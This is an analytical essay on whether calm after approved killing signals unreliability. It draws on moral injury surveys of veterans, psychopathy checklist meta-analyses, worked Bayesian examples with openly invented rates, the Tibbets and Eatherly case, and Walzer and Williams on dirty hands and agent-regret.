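When a soldier shoots at a car that fails to stop and his shots kill a family, his superiors may approve of his decision to shoot, but nobody wanted the deaths. *The role of measurement in moral injury care* notes that people can follow the rules of engagement and still believe they have violated a moral duty, such as the duty to care for the vulnerable. A soldier who feels guilty in this way has broken no rule that his army enforces, so he is a counterexample to the claim that people feel guilt only when they break their own group's rules. Sznycer's theory predicts his guilt, because the harm was accidental.

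*Development of a Group Psychotherapy for Combat Veterans With Moral Injury* cites estimates that 40 to 60 per cent of American combat infantry in Iraq and Afghanistan killed enemy fighters, and that 10 to 30 per cent killed non-combatants. A study that records only whether veterans have killed therefore combines killing enemy fighters, the clearest case of approved violence, with killing non-combatants, where approval is much less clear.

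Armies forbid the abuse of civilians and prisoners, but a soldier's comrades may not object to it. In a 2006 field survey that Litz and colleagues cite, 45 per cent of soldiers and Marines in Iraq agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, while 17 per cent thought troops should treat non-combatants as insurgents. A year later, 5 per cent of those surveyed admitted mistreating civilians, and 11 per cent admitted damaging property unnecessarily. A soldier whose unit regards every local as an enemy may have the unit's approval for acts that could put him on trial. The British Psychological Society, discussing the Norwegian study, asked whether soldiers who are unharmed by killing enemies might become more willing to kill captives or civilians they have come to see as the enemy.

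Taking part in abuse is more closely linked to illness than combat is. Vietnam veterans who said they had witnessed or taken part in atrocities were more likely to have chronic PTSD, and taking part appeared to be worse than watching. These veterans tended to relive the events and avoid reminders of them, but they were not unusually jumpy or on guard. Fear is therefore an unlikely cause, because prolonged danger usually makes people jumpy.

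Marx, Foley and colleagues (2010), in *Combat‐related guilt mediates the relations between exposure to combat‐related abusive violence*, tested whether guilt helps explain why exposure to abusive violence is statistically linked to PTSD and major depression. Their sample was 1,323 male Vietnam veterans, according to Kerr, Romaniuk and colleagues. Guilt explained part of both links. Because depressed people tend to blame themselves, some of the guilt may have been a result of illness.

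A 1999 analysis by Alan Fontana and Robert Rosenheck gives some reason to doubt that abuse harms those who commit it because it is forbidden, while lawful killing is safe. Maguen (2010) reports that when they removed killing from their measure of atrocities, the remaining atrocities no longer significantly predicted PTSD symptoms. Armies forbid non-lethal abuse too, so if breaking the rules were what made veterans ill, those atrocities should still have predicted symptoms. The result suggests that having killed someone matters in its own right, though non-lethal abuse is also less serious, so its effect may have been too small to detect.

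### How common moral injury is

In the most detailed recent survey, *The prevalence of moral distress and moral injury among U.S. veterans* (2025), Litz, Walker and colleagues questioned a representative sample of 3,002 veterans, only a third of whom had served in a war zone. About 45 per cent had experienced something that violated their moral code, in the armed forces or elsewhere. When this group was asked to choose the worst such event, only 14 per cent chose something they had done or failed to do. The rest chose something they had witnessed or a wrong someone else had done to them.

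Of the veterans, 5.9 per cent had moral injury. The veterans' own acts were the most harmful kind of event. The published percentages imply that about 28 per cent of those who chose an act or failure of their own had moral injury, compared with about 8 per cent of those who chose something they had witnessed. Veterans whose moral injury came mainly from their own conduct therefore made up about 1.8 per cent of the sample, and some of that conduct was unrelated to killing or war.

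The total depends on the researchers' cut-off, which they based on how unusual a score was because clinicians have no agreed test for moral injury. They classed another 4.1 per cent of the veterans, who scored just below the cut-off, as having moral distress. Only veterans who reported a violation of their moral code answered the questions about symptoms. A veteran who had killed and saw nothing wrong in it would have reported no violation, so the survey would have grouped him with veterans who had never fired a shot.

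The total for veterans was similar in a second American survey, at 6.5 per cent, although that survey used a different questionnaire and included more people who had been to war. Maguen's *Prevalence of moral injury in nationally representative samples of combat veterans* compared combat veterans with healthcare workers and first responders such as firefighters. Combat veterans were about twice as likely as first responders to have moral injury, but no more likely than healthcare workers, whose job does not involve killing enemies. Much moral injury must therefore have causes other than killing, such as having to ration care or being unable to help.

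In *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, 504 Swedish veterans, about a quarter of the sample, said they had faced a morally challenging situation on deployment. They described ambulances that were not allowed into a bombed city, a wounded woman whom their own hospital refused to fly in, and commanders who would not let them rescue a police post under attack. Their superiors had approved or ordered what these soldiers did, and some of the soldiers were distressed because they had obeyed. Only eight of the 504 met the cut-off for moral injury.

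#### Who is missing from the samples

Many studies of veterans recruit people who are already seeking treatment. Most veterans who killed and felt fine have no reason to see a therapist, so these studies leave them out and probably overestimate how often killing leads to guilt.

But clinics also miss some of the people who feel most guilty. Litz and colleagues think many veterans say nothing because they are ashamed or fear that people will shun them. Therapists may unintentionally discourage them from talking by showing that they would rather not hear about an atrocity. Some therapists worry that treatment would excuse a crime, or are unsure whether someone who committed violence should qualify for compensation. Clinics also miss veterans who have died. Researchers have associated exposure to atrocities with suicidal behaviour, so the survivors may be less troubled than the whole group that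 went to war.

Representative surveys avoid the first problem but only reduce the second. People may find it easier to admit something in an online questionnaire than to a therapist, but someone who has hidden what he did for forty years may still not disclose it in a survey that pays $20.

### Approval and atonement together

An institution can approve of killing and still help its members atone for it. Litz and colleagues tried their treatment in the United States Marine Corps, which trains people to kill. After patients go back over what happened, the later steps include a dialogue with a benevolent moral authority, then reparation and forgiveness. A Marine could presumably ask forgiveness for an act his commanders wanted him to carry out, without anyone having to decide that the order was wrong.

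This is hard to reconcile with the idea that approval and guilt exclude each other. A group may think a killing was necessary and also that the person who did it has something to put right. The idea leaves no room for this, because it assumes that a group makes a single judgment of each act and that a permitted act leaves nothing to atone for. The treatment is only weak evidence that the Marine Corps holds both views, because an employer may pay for therapy without sharing the patient's view of what he did. It does show that a Marine can hold both and remain in the Marines.

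The treatment that Litz and colleagues propose encourages a soldier to see his act as a product of exceptional circumstances, which Bandura might call an excuse that shifts responsibility to the war. But the soldier has to accept responsibility and feel the guilt before he limits what he concludes about himself from the act. The executioner who insisted that he had merely strapped down a leg never got as far as accepting responsibility.

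This kind of guilt could still be a poor guide to who is dependable. Litz and colleagues expect moral injury to be more likely in people prone to shame or to negative emotions generally. They cite research in which the second tendency, called neuroticism, was more closely related to self-condemnation than conscientiousness was. So the soldiers who suffer most over lawful killing may be the most anxious rather than the most likely to keep a promise. The four-step argument needs a direct comparison of these two groups, and no study mentioned here made one.

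### When the approving circle is gone

In the comments on *Guilt*, rwallace predicted that perpetrators would feel guilt once their circle collapsed and a hostile society had them in its power. rwallace based this on accounts of crimes, from gang violence to the Holocaust, that were punished late and unexpectedly. The prediction combines two changes, because perpetrators lose the people who approved of them and also come under the power of people who condemn them.

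Veterans let us consider the first change without the second. While a soldier serves, his training, his leaders and his comrades' behaviour all help him accept what he has done. Litz and colleagues think most soldiers manage this, but that some find it harder after they leave the army and live among civilians. They have lost the daily company of people who took the killing for granted, but no hostile court is judging them, and their country may still be proud of them.

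If this is right, guilt can appear when approval merely fades. The guilt is also unlikely to be a performance, because many of these veterans hide it and expect to lose friends if others find out. A few may have a motive to exaggerate, since a diagnosis can bring compensation. But the claim about leaving the army rests on clinical judgement. To test it, researchers would have to question the same soldiers before and after discharge, and account for their being older and having had longer to think by the second interview.

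A defendant whose regime has fallen, by contrast, has a strong incentive to look sorry. One of Alexander's commenters pointed out that prosecutors stress a defendant's lack of remorse to get a longer sentence, while defendants seek a shorter one by claiming they have already suffered a great deal of guilt.

An official who feels sincere remorse at his trial may not have changed his mind about the victims. Another commenter suggested that guilt began as fear of a superior. If so, it would vanish in anyone who had nobody above him and return as soon as someone who disapproved had power over him. The official could then feel real anguish before his judges and lose it if his party came back to power.

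Two other remarks in the thread suggest the opposite. One is that some criminals say they feel relieved when the police catch them, which suggests that guilt may ease once punishment is certain. The other is that prison takes an offender away from the people he would feel guilty in front of and puts him among others who have done the same or worse. If the victors imprison a fallen regime's officials together, the officials may still have the approval from one another that kept them calm.

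These explanations predict different behaviour after the fall:

| What happens to the perpetrator | What he should do |
|---|---|
| He accepts a rule that covers his victims | Stay remorseful after the sentence, and admit acts that nobody has proved |
| He fears the people now in power | Feel remorse until they lose their hold on him |
| He wants a lighter sentence | Express remorse at the trial, and only for what the court already knows |
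| His old circle survives in prison | Show little remorse, except perhaps to outsiders |

These explanations are hard to separate in a trial, because the new rule, the new power and the chance of leniency all come at the same time. Confessions made after a final sentence, or by someone who was never going to face charges, are better evidence of a change of mind. Comparing convicted perpetrators with others who did the same things and kept their positions would also help. If those who kept their positions remained calm for decades while the convicted became remorseful, the passage of time could not explain the difference, though fear and the chance of leniency still could.

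The timing of a confession can mislead in another way. A man who has doubts about a massacre while his comrades are celebrating it has good reason to hide them. If he speaks once the regime has fallen, observers may think the collapse created his guilt, when it only made the guilt safe to express. Executioners have kept silent even among themselves, so an observer might see little sign of such doubts while the killing continues.

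### How often the premise holds

None of these surveys measured guilt among people who had killed lawfully, so any estimate has to combine different samples. *Moral Injury and COVID‐Related Stress Among Post‐9/11 Veterans* draws on a 2013 study of 564 American combat veterans, about 11 per cent of whom agreed moderately or strongly that they had violated their own moral code. If about a third of the 564 had killed an enemy, as in the 2003 survey, and every violation was a killing, about a third of those who had killed believed that doing so violated their moral code.

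That estimate could be too high, since some of the violations must have been other acts, such as abandoning a wounded man. It could also be too low, because it leaves out people who agreed only slightly and people who would not admit it. The soldiers in the two samples also fought in different wars. Still, the estimate suggests that most soldiers who kill armed enemies do not come to believe they did something seriously wrong. The Norwegian results from Afghanistan suggest the same.

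Most soldiers who kill an armed enemy on a mission where everyone expects killing therefore probably feel no guilt, at least while they live among people who share that expectation. Even in this group, as many as one in three may feel guilt. The premise that approved violence brings no guilt fits peacekeepers less well, and it is weakest for soldiers who killed civilians by mistake or who have since left the army.

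## What an observer can infer when no guilt is shown

If a soldier has killed with his side's approval and seems calm about it, an observer can't tell much without knowing how often reliable and unreliable soldiers are calm in that situation. Bayes' rule turns those proportions into an answer. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. An observer who thinks a man is 70 per cent likely to be reliable gives odds of 7 to 3. Once he learns whether the man feels guilty, he should revise them:

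new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how often reliable and unreliable people show a given reaction. If reliable people show it more often, the ratio is above one and the observer should raise his estimate that the person is reliable; if they show it less often, he should lower it. If both groups show it equally often, the ratio is one and his estimate should not change.

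### Worked examples with invented numbers

All the rates in these examples are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, partly because surveys of veterans don't measure how well people keep their promises. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 people are reliable and, for now, that the observer can see who feels guilty.

In a group of 700 reliable and 300 unreliable people, consider harm that everyone forbids, such as robbing a neighbour. If 90 per cent of the reliable people and 30 per cent of the unreliable people would feel guilty about it, then 70 reliable people and 210 unreliable people would feel no guilt. A person who feels none therefore has a 25 per cent chance of being reliable. In odds, multiplying 7 to 3 by the likelihood ratio of 10/70, or 1/7, gives 1 to 3.

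Now suppose the harm is a killing that the group approves of, and only 10 per cent of reliable people and 5 per cent of unreliable people feel guilty. In a group of 1,000 people, 700 of them reliable, 630 reliable people and 285 unreliable people feel no guilt. Seeing no guilt therefore lowers the estimated chance that a person is reliable only slightly, from 70 to about 69 per cent. Seeing guilt raises it to 82 per cent, because 70 of the 85 people who feel guilty are reliable.

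Guilt over approved killing may be more common than that. If 40 per cent of reliable people and 10 per cent of unreliable people feel it, calm lowers the estimated chance that someone is reliable to 61 per cent, and guilt raises it to 90 per cent.

| Kind of harm (invented rates) | Reliable people who feel guilty | Unreliable people who feel guilty | Estimate after calm | Estimate after guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
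| Forbidden | 90% | 30% | 25% | 88% |
| Approved, guilt rare | 10% | 5% | 69% | 82% |
| Approved, guilt commoner | 40% | 10% | 61% | 90% |

When guilt is rare, seeing it can be quite informative even though its absence is almost worthless as evidence. Before the observer looks, his estimate is 70 per cent, and the estimates he might reach afterwards, weighted by how often each occurs, must also average 70 per cent. With the rare rates, he sees guilt in 8.5 per cent of people and calm in 91.5 per cent, so a rise of 12 points when he sees guilt balances a fall of about one point when he sees calm.

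The same reasoning limits how much calm can count against someone, even if the observer doesn't know which people feel guilty. The worst case for calm people is that everyone who feels guilty is reliable. In that case, if a share *g* of all 1,000 people feel guilty, the estimated chance that a calm person is reliable falls to (0.7 − *g*)/(1 − *g*). When *g* is 10 per cent, that is 67 per cent. If a third of soldiers feel guilty after killing an armed enemy, the rough estimate from surveys of American veterans, it is 55 per cent. An observer who begins at 70 per cent should therefore still think a calm soldier is more likely to be reliable than not. The likelihood ratio of close to one in the four-step argument is right if guilt is rare. If a third of soldiers feel guilty, the ratio could be as low as about 0.52, but only if no unreliable soldier does.

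#### Hidden and pretended guilt

Observers can see whether someone shows guilt, but they have to guess whether he feels it. Someone who has robbed his neighbour has a good reason to hide his guilt, because showing it could put him in prison. If half of the people who feel guilty about a forbidden act hide it, the estimate for someone who shows nothing is 60 per cent instead of 25. How much a robber's apparent lack of remorse counts against him therefore depends on how free he was to show remorse.

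When real guilt is rare, even a little feigned remorse can make displays of remorse much less informative. In the example of the approved killing, 10 per cent of reliable people and 5 per cent of unreliable people feel guilty. If another 5 in every 100 unreliable people fake remorse, both groups show it equally often, and it no longer helps an observer tell them apart. Soldiers have little reason to pretend among comrades who approve of the killing, so one who shows remorse to them is probably sincere. They have more reason to pretend in front of people who admire remorse.

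### When everyone reacts alike

In a signalling game, one player knows something about himself, such as whether he is reliable, and another player has to judge it from what he does. The observer can tell reliable players from unreliable ones if they behave differently, but learns nothing if they all behave the same way, which game theorists call pooling. When everybody in a regiment is calm after a battle, they are pooling, so an observer can't tell from their calm which of them are reliable.

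Players in a signalling game choose their signals, and they pool, or all send the same one, because a different signal wouldn't benefit them. Most soldiers, though, don't choose to be calm. If they have absorbed the same rule about killing enemies, they react alike without any strategy. The observer learns equally little in both cases, but the uniformity would end for different reasons. Players who had chosen silence would apologise as soon as it benefited them, whereas soldiers who sincerely saw nothing wrong would have to change their minds or pretend to feel guilt.

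Nearly everyone in a group may also express remorse. Suppose that, on their lawyers' advice, 98 per cent of convicted defendants who will keep the law in future tell the judge they are sorry, as do 90 per cent of those who won't. These numbers are also invented. An apology then raises the estimated chance that a defendant will keep the law from 70 per cent to only 72, but the lack of one lowers it to 32. The calm of soldiers and the apologies of defendants are both weak evidence because nearly everyone in their position behaves that way.

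Suppose one member of a calm regiment breaks down in tears. If guilt had no chance of occurring in either kind of soldier, an observer can't use Bayes' rule to interpret the tears, because the likelihood ratio is zero divided by zero. Game theorists have to add an assumption about how players interpret a signal that nobody was expected to send. Some of the man's comrades might think he was unusually scrupulous, and others might think he was ill or about to inform on them. In real regiments the chance is small rather than zero, but people who have hardly ever seen the reaction still have too little experience to judge what sort of soldier has it.

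### The same soldier in the eyes of a commander and a villager

All these figures measure reliability as a single trait. A commander mostly wants soldiers who reliably follow the rules, while a villager in occupied territory needs them to show restraint beyond the rules, since the rules may permit them to burn her house. The two can therefore correctly reach different conclusions about the same calm soldier.

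Suppose again that there are 1,000 soldiers and that 310 of them feel guilty about a permitted killing. Suppose also that 700 have rule-keeping reliability and 700 have restraint beyond the rules, though they needn't be the same 700. The number of guilty soldiers is fixed, but guilt can still be distributed differently with respect to each disposition:

| What the observer wants to know (invented rates) | Soldiers with the disposition who feel guilty | Soldiers without it who feel guilty | Estimate after calm | Estimate after guilt |
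|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will he keep the rules, if guilt has no connection with rule-keeping? | 31% | 31% | 70% | 70% |
| Will he keep the rules, if guilt makes soldiers disobey? | 28% | 38% | 73% | 63% |
| Will he hold back when the rules permit harm? | 40% | 10% | 61% | 90% |

People who feel guilt could plausibly be less likely to follow rules. Huckleberry Finn's sympathy for Jim made him break rules he believed in, and the guilt-prone participants who seem to have lied about a die roll did so to spare someone a tedious task. If soldiers who feel guilty about lawful killing are also more inclined to evade orders, a commander has some reason to prefer the calm ones, though the villager would be right to prefer the guilty ones.

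Her starting estimate should probably be lower than his, too. Armies select and train soldiers to follow rules, but they have less reason to look for people who will spare an enemy they could lawfully kill. If only 400 of the 1,000 soldiers have restraint beyond the rules, and 55 per cent of these and 15 per cent of the rest feel guilty, the number who feel guilty is again 310. A calm soldier then has a 26 per cent chance of being restrained. That figure is alarming for the villager, but it is low mainly because she started at 40 per cent, and his calm lowered it by only 14 points.

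### Missing remorse for crimes

Missing remorse ought to be most informative after a crime, because the offender has broken a rule that his society upholds. Courts and prisons have a standard way to record it, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed. The rater interviews the offender, reads his institutional file and scores 20 items, giving each a 0 if the trait is absent, 1 if it is present to some degree and 2 if it is clearly present.

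Lack of remorse or guilt is one of the items. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study that used the German version, lists it as one of four emotional traits, along with shallow feelings, lack of empathy and failure to accept responsibility. Four other items cover how the offender deals with people, including charm, grandiosity and lying. Researchers usually group these eight items as Factor 1, the core personality traits of psychopathy. Factor 2 covers behaviour, including impulsiveness, irresponsibility, juvenile delinquency and breaking the conditions of an early release.

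The highest possible score on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised is 40, and the usual threshold for psychopathy is 25 or 30. Lack of remorse adds at most 2 points, so an offender who feels remorse could still pass the threshold. The total score therefore doesn't measure missing guilt, and research on "psychopaths" can help here only if it separates lack of remorse from the other traits.

#### Emotional and behavioural items as predictors

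The most useful comparison comes from Camp, Skeem and colleagues (2010), in *Do core interpersonal and affective traits of PCL-R psychopathy interact with antisocial behavior...*. They combined 32 results covering 10,555 people and asked what each half of the psychopathy checklist adds to the other. The behavioural half had an effect of 0.40 of a standard deviation on violence, and the half that contains lack of remorse had an effect of 0.11. The researchers also tested whether coldness makes an impulsive person with a long record especially dangerous, but the two halves together predicted no more than the sum of their separate effects.

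We can apply Bayes' rule to these effects if we assume that scores form a bell curve of the same width among violent and non-violent people. If an offender starts with a 70 per cent chance of not being violent, a score above the midpoint between the two groups on the behavioural half lowers that chance to about 63 per cent. A score above the midpoint on the half that includes remorse lowers it to 68 per cent. A score two standard deviations above the midpoint lowers it to 51 per cent on the behavioural half, but only to 65 per cent on the half that includes remorse. The drop to 25 per cent in the invented example of forbidden harm therefore looks far too steep for offenders whose record the observer already knows.

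Other meta-analyses mostly agree that the emotional traits are the weaker predictor. Yang, Wong and Coid (2010), in *The efficacy of violence prediction*, compared nine tools for assessing the risk of violence, using 28 reports published between 1999 and 2008. All the tools and their subscales predicted violence moderately well except Factor 1, which did no better than chance among men. *The four facets of the Psychopathy Checklist, Youth Version and recidivism* combined 16 samples of young people followed over time. Only the lifestyle and antisocial items were significantly related to both general and violent reoffending, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.24.

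An older review that Hare co-wrote, *Psychopathy and recidivism*, also found that behavioural traits predicted general reoffending better than emotional and interpersonal traits did, but that the two contributed equally to predicting violent reoffending. The reports that Yang and colleagues analysed appeared after that review, so the difference may come from newer samples or methods. Taken alone, the emotional and interpersonal traits predict somewhat better than the effect of 0.11 suggests, because people who have them often have a bad record too. An observer who knows nothing about a man's past can therefore learn more from his coldness than a parole board that has his file.

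*Psychopathy and dangerousness*, a broader review by Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo, pooled ten meta-analyses with about 77,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.28 between psychopathy and outcomes such as aggression and reoffending. That is roughly as strong as the link between criminal history and reoffending, although it fell to 0.21 when clinicians did the rating. The pooled figure mostly concerns psychopathy as a whole. Gillespie and colleagues had planned to compare its separate factors but could not, because earlier reviews had reported them too inconsistently. Some measures of psychopathy also count past misconduct, so part of the correlation may be past behaviour predicting future behaviour.

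#### Whether raters can see that remorse is missing

Missing remorse may also be a poor predictor because raters cannot recognise it. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises a 2025 review in which Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues examined 66 studies that tested empathy in people assessed with the checklist. The reviewers noted that clinicians find lack of remorse and lack of empathy hard to score consistently. Of the 1,672 reported results, 89 per cent showed no statistically significant difference in empathy.

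Counting non-significant results is crude, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. Still, non-significant results were slightly more common in the studies with more statistical power, and one would expect the opposite if there were a sizeable difference. Empathy also differs from remorse, since a man may recognise fear in a photograph and feel nothing about having caused it. But clinicians with hours of interviews and a file apparently judge people to be colder than their test results indicate, and a juror watching a defendant from across the room has much less information.

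This helps reconcile the weak results for Factor 1 with the finding that guilt-prone jail inmates reoffended less. The inmates reported their own reactions, whereas the checklist records someone else's impression, mixed with impressions of charm and dishonesty. Guilt could restrain people quite strongly even if observers were poor at noticing its absence.

Some offenders are also calm for reasons unrelated to a cold character. A wrongly convicted prisoner shows no remorse for the crime because he didn't commit it. A gang member whose friends approved of a shooting is more like a soldier than like a man who robbed his neighbour in secret. A parole board would need to know whose rules he was following before it could learn anything from his lack of remorse, and it would then learn mainly how he would behave if he went back to the gang.

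If a lack of remorse adds so little to what a criminal's record already predicts, an observer should expect it to add even less after a lawful killing, which gives reliable people less reason to feel guilty. The comparison is imperfect because people in prison samples have already broken rules, and the traits might predict more in a wider population. But it gives no reason to distrust a soldier who feels no guilt about a lawful killing.

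### Two airmen from the Hiroshima mission

On 6 August 1945 Colonel Paul Tibbets flew the Enola Gay to Hiroshima and dropped the first atomic bomb used in war. About an hour earlier, Major Claude Eatherly had flown over the city in another B-29, the Straight Flush, to check the weather. He reported that it was good, turned for home, and was far away when the bomb exploded.

Tibbets said for the rest of his life that he had no regrets. He stayed in the air force until 1966, retired as a brigadier general and later became president of an aviation company. Eatherly left the service in 1947 after cheating on a training course. In the 1950s he served a year for forgery, and he was also convicted of breaking and entering. In 1959 he avoided prosecution for robbery by entering a veterans' hospital in Waco, Texas. He said the bombing had filled him with horror, and he wrote letters of apology and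 sent money to Hiroshima.

Anyone who judged the two men by their remorse would have trusted the wrong one to keep the rules. But people dispute what Eatherly's remorse amounted to. In hospital, he began corresponding with the German philosopher Günther Anders, who campaigned against nuclear weapons, and their letters were published in 1961 as *Burning Conscience*. Anders believed the remorse was genuine and became his friend and ally. In the sympathetic version of the story, even Eatherly's crimes came from guilt. In this account, he wanted to discredit the myth of the war hero, so he held up banks without taking anything and gave the money from a forged cheque to a fund for the children of Hiroshima.

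The American journalist William Bradford Huie rejected this in *The Hiroshima Pilot* (1964). He pointed out that Eatherly had kept training for possible atomic missions after the war. Huie thought peace campaigners had invented or exaggerated much of the story, and that Eatherly had gone along with it because he wanted attention. One of Eatherly's crew suggested he was upset because the raid hadn't made him famous. Tibbets couldn't understand the guilt, since Eatherly had neither taken part in the attack nor seen the explosion.

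Huie was an imperfect judge of the evidence. He paid people for interviews, and he altered the story in his article on the murder of Emmett Till when he couldn't get legal releases from some of the men involved. Ronnie Dugger's *Dark Star* (1967) disputed parts of Huie's case against Eatherly. Both sides may have been partly right, and a mentally ill man may have felt real guilt and also enjoyed the attention it brought him.

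If Huie was right, Eatherly was only pretending to feel guilty, and we can learn nothing from his behaviour about people who really do. If the sympathetic version is right, guilt made him less likely to obey the law, as Mr. Dewey's angel might if she drove him to rob banks instead of whipping himself. Eatherly cheated in the air force before he showed public remorse, which makes it harder to blame guilt for all his rule-breaking. Neither side of the dispute had much reason to think he could be relied on to follow rules.

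Two cases, Tibbets and Eatherly, cannot settle whether guilt goes with reliability. Under the invented rates used earlier, guilt over an approved killing is rare but twice as common among reliable people as among unreliable ones. Out of 1,000 airmen, 630 would be calm and reliable like Tibbets, 15 would be remorseful and unreliable like Eatherly, and 70 would be remorseful and reliable. Those 70 would interest newspapers less than Eatherly, a bomber pilot who robbed banks.

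Even if someone had picked one calm airman and one remorseful airman at random, finding that the calm one was reliable and the remorseful one was not would be weak evidence against a connection between guilt and reliability. With the same rates, the chance of that result would be about 12 per cent, compared with 21 per cent if there were no connection. The pair would therefore favour "no connection" by a factor of about 1.7. But these two were not picked at random, because people know of Eatherly for his strange story.

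The men also differed in much more than remorse. Tibbets had commanded the whole group and had a long career among people who honoured him for the mission, while Eatherly had lost the career he wanted and spent long periods in psychiatric care. Any of this could explain why Tibbets kept out of trouble. His orderly life is also hardly evidence of restraint beyond the rules, because a man can obey every rule for decades without having to decide whether to spare someone he was permitted to kill.

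## The case for wanting regret even over justified harm

Paul Tibbets said he had no regrets about Hiroshima. Someone could agree with him that the bombing was necessary and still find his lack of regret worrying. A villager in occupied territory has the same worry about a soldier she meets, because the next harm he does may not be necessary. If he felt nothing when he had to hurt people, she has little reason to think he would mind hurting them when he didn't have to.

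This is the most serious objection to the four-step argument. Someone who makes it can accept that the group approved of the act, and even that the group was right, and still consider calm a bad sign. The objection concerns restraint beyond what the rules require, and philosophers have developed it mainly for political leaders.

### The politician with dirty hands

The problem of dirty hands arises when someone, usually a political leader, does something wrong because it is necessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, the idea goes back to Machiavelli, and the American political theorist Michael Walzer took the name from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. *50 Years of Dirty Hands* (Nick and de Wijze, 2023) surveys the debate started by an article of Walzer's.

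In one of his two main examples in *Political Action*, Walzer (1973) describes a decent candidate who needs the support of a dishonest ward boss, a local politician who controls votes. In return, the boss wants contracts for building schools. If the election matters enough, the candidate's supporters hope he will make the deal, but they want someone with scruples to make it.

In the other case, a new leader has won office by promising to end a colonial war, and has often said that torture is always wrong. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, set to explode within 24 hours. The leader orders the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where the bombs are.

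Walzer thinks this leader may have done the best thing he could and still have committed a moral crime. The leader should believe that he is guilty, not just feel bad, and Walzer calls his willingness to admit and bear that guilt "the only evidence he can offer us" of his character. In Walzer's view, the leader would have been too good for politics if he had refused to give the order, and not good enough if he had given it and denied any guilt.

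The guilt matters as evidence because a scrupulous leader and a ruthless one would both order the torture. The public can't tell them apart by what they did, so it has to look at how they feel about it.

But Walzer does not ask for guilt over every approved killing. St Augustine's soldier is sad to kill in a just war but does not think it wrong, and Walzer doesn't accuse him of lacking a conscience. Walzer also discusses firing squads in which some rifles contain blanks, so nobody knows who fired a fatal shot. If the men rightly believe the execution is justified, he is glad when the trick spares them guilt. But one of them might believe the prisoner is innocent and take part for some overriding political reason. If the blanks comfort him too, Walzer concludes that he did not seriously believe the prisoner was innocent.

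Walzer's test is therefore whether a person's feelings match the rules he claims to hold. A soldier who sincerely sees nothing wrong in killing armed enemies can pass it without feeling guilt. A sultan would fail it if he called fratricide a terrible sin that the peace of the empire required, then committed it and felt nothing. Machiavelli taught that the founder of a republic may have to murder his brother, as Romulus did, but as Walzer points out, he never described how such a man should feel afterwards, so he would not have helped the sultan's subjects judge their ruler.

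Some Christian writers expected some form of penance even from soldiers in a just war. Walzer quotes Basil the Great, a fourth-century bishop, who distinguished killing in war from murder but suggested that soldiers who had killed should stay away from communion for three years. Walzer thinks this treats the soldier as unclean more than guilty. Even so, Basil permitted the killing and thought the killer had something to make up for, a combination that step 2 of the argument leaves out.

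### Reluctance when harm is necessary

Walzer is mostly interested in what a leader's guilt reveals about the rules he accepts. In *Politics and Moral Character*, the English philosopher Bernard Williams connects a leader's feelings more directly with his later actions. Williams writes mainly about the ordinary unpleasantness of politics, such as lying, breaking promises and sacrificing the interests of deserving people to those of undeserving ones.

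Some broken obligations leave nothing to feel uneasy about. If a man misses an appointment because he stopped to save a drowning child, the friend who waited for him has no complaint once he explains. Williams thinks many political acts are different because the victims can still justly complain that the politician wronged them, even though he had sufficient reason to deceive them or let them down. Williams calls what is left over a moral remainder. He would worry about a politician who explained the situation to the victims and sincerely thought their complaint was a misunderstanding.

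He then argues that politicians who are not reluctant to do such things when they are necessary are unlikely to refuse when they are unnecessary. His main reason is that nobody is simply disposed to be right every time. Judgement depends on habits of feeling, and on which objections people in a group expect their colleagues to take seriously. A cabinet whose members never feel uneasy about lying will probably stop asking whether a particular lie is needed. His other reason is that reluctance is correct even when the act is necessary, because someone is still wronged. By reluctance he means both hesitation before the decision and disquiet that remains after it.

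Williams's claim is about people without reluctance. He doesn't say that reluctant people will hold back, and Himmler's stomach convulsions show that a man can feel sick about a crime and carry on with it. If Williams is right, calm is a bad sign, but distress isn't necessarily a good one. The invented rates for approved killing gave the opposite pattern, in which guilt was quite informative and calm was almost uninformative.

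Soldiers are a problem for his view if reluctance means guilt. Most soldiers who kill an armed enemy probably feel no guilt, so on this reading most of them would be unlikely to hold back from unnecessary violence. Yet few of the American troops surveyed in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians. Some surely kept quiet, and rules and courts martial restrain soldiers in ways they don't restrain a prime minister. But the survey suggests either that many people without guilt can hold back, at least under discipline, or that reluctance includes milder feelings that a question about guilt would miss.

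### Testing the claim about dispositions

Williams argues from how judgement works and offers no data. To test his premise, researchers would need people who had all done the same harm when it was necessary. Otherwise, they would only be comparing people who act with people who refuse. They would measure how reluctant each person was, then observe what each did when the harm was no longer necessary but still permitted. If Williams's premise is right, the less reluctant people would continue to do harm more often.

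Caspar's shock experiments come close to this design, because the same people acted both under orders and by choice. If those who felt worst about the ordered shocks also gave the fewest when they were free to choose, that would be modest support for Williams, since an experimenter's order is not the same as necessity and giving a shock for 5 cents is very different from torture.

A positive result would also need careful interpretation. People might hold back because they were squeamish or afraid of blame, and squeamishness would not stop a leader who gives orders from a distance. Reluctance can also wear off, as it did for the executioner who was deeply affected only the first time. A leader who has repeatedly overcome his scruples may no longer have the ones that made people trust him, so researchers would have to measure reluctance more than once.

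Williams also considers the common view that nobody should order what he would not be prepared to do himself. He rejects it because a politician prepared to do the violence himself might be far too willing to order it. This suggests another test, which would compare officials who had carried out violence in earlier careers with those who had not. But Williams's remark concerns willingness, which experience could increase by hardening people or reduce by making them more cautious.

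### Regret without fault

Williams also described a feeling that requires no wrongdoing, which he called agent-regret. In his 1976 essay *Moral Luck*, he imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Everyone who saw the accident may regret it, but the driver regrets it as the person who did it, and may want to make up for it even though he can't.

Other people will rightly try to comfort the driver by telling him he was not to blame. But Williams thought they would feel some doubt about a driver who accepted this too easily. They want him to recover, but they also want it to take some effort.

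Agent-regret differs from guilt in the strict sense because the driver need not believe he did anything wrong. People can't reasonably expect a soldier who has killed lawfully to feel guilty if he sincerely believes he acted rightly, but they can still hope that he thinks of the dead man as someone he killed, and not just as one of the war's casualties. Augustine's sad soldier would satisfy them. A survey question about whether veterans violated their own moral code would not detect this feeling, so a soldier who counts as calm in such a survey may not be calm in the way that should worry a villager.

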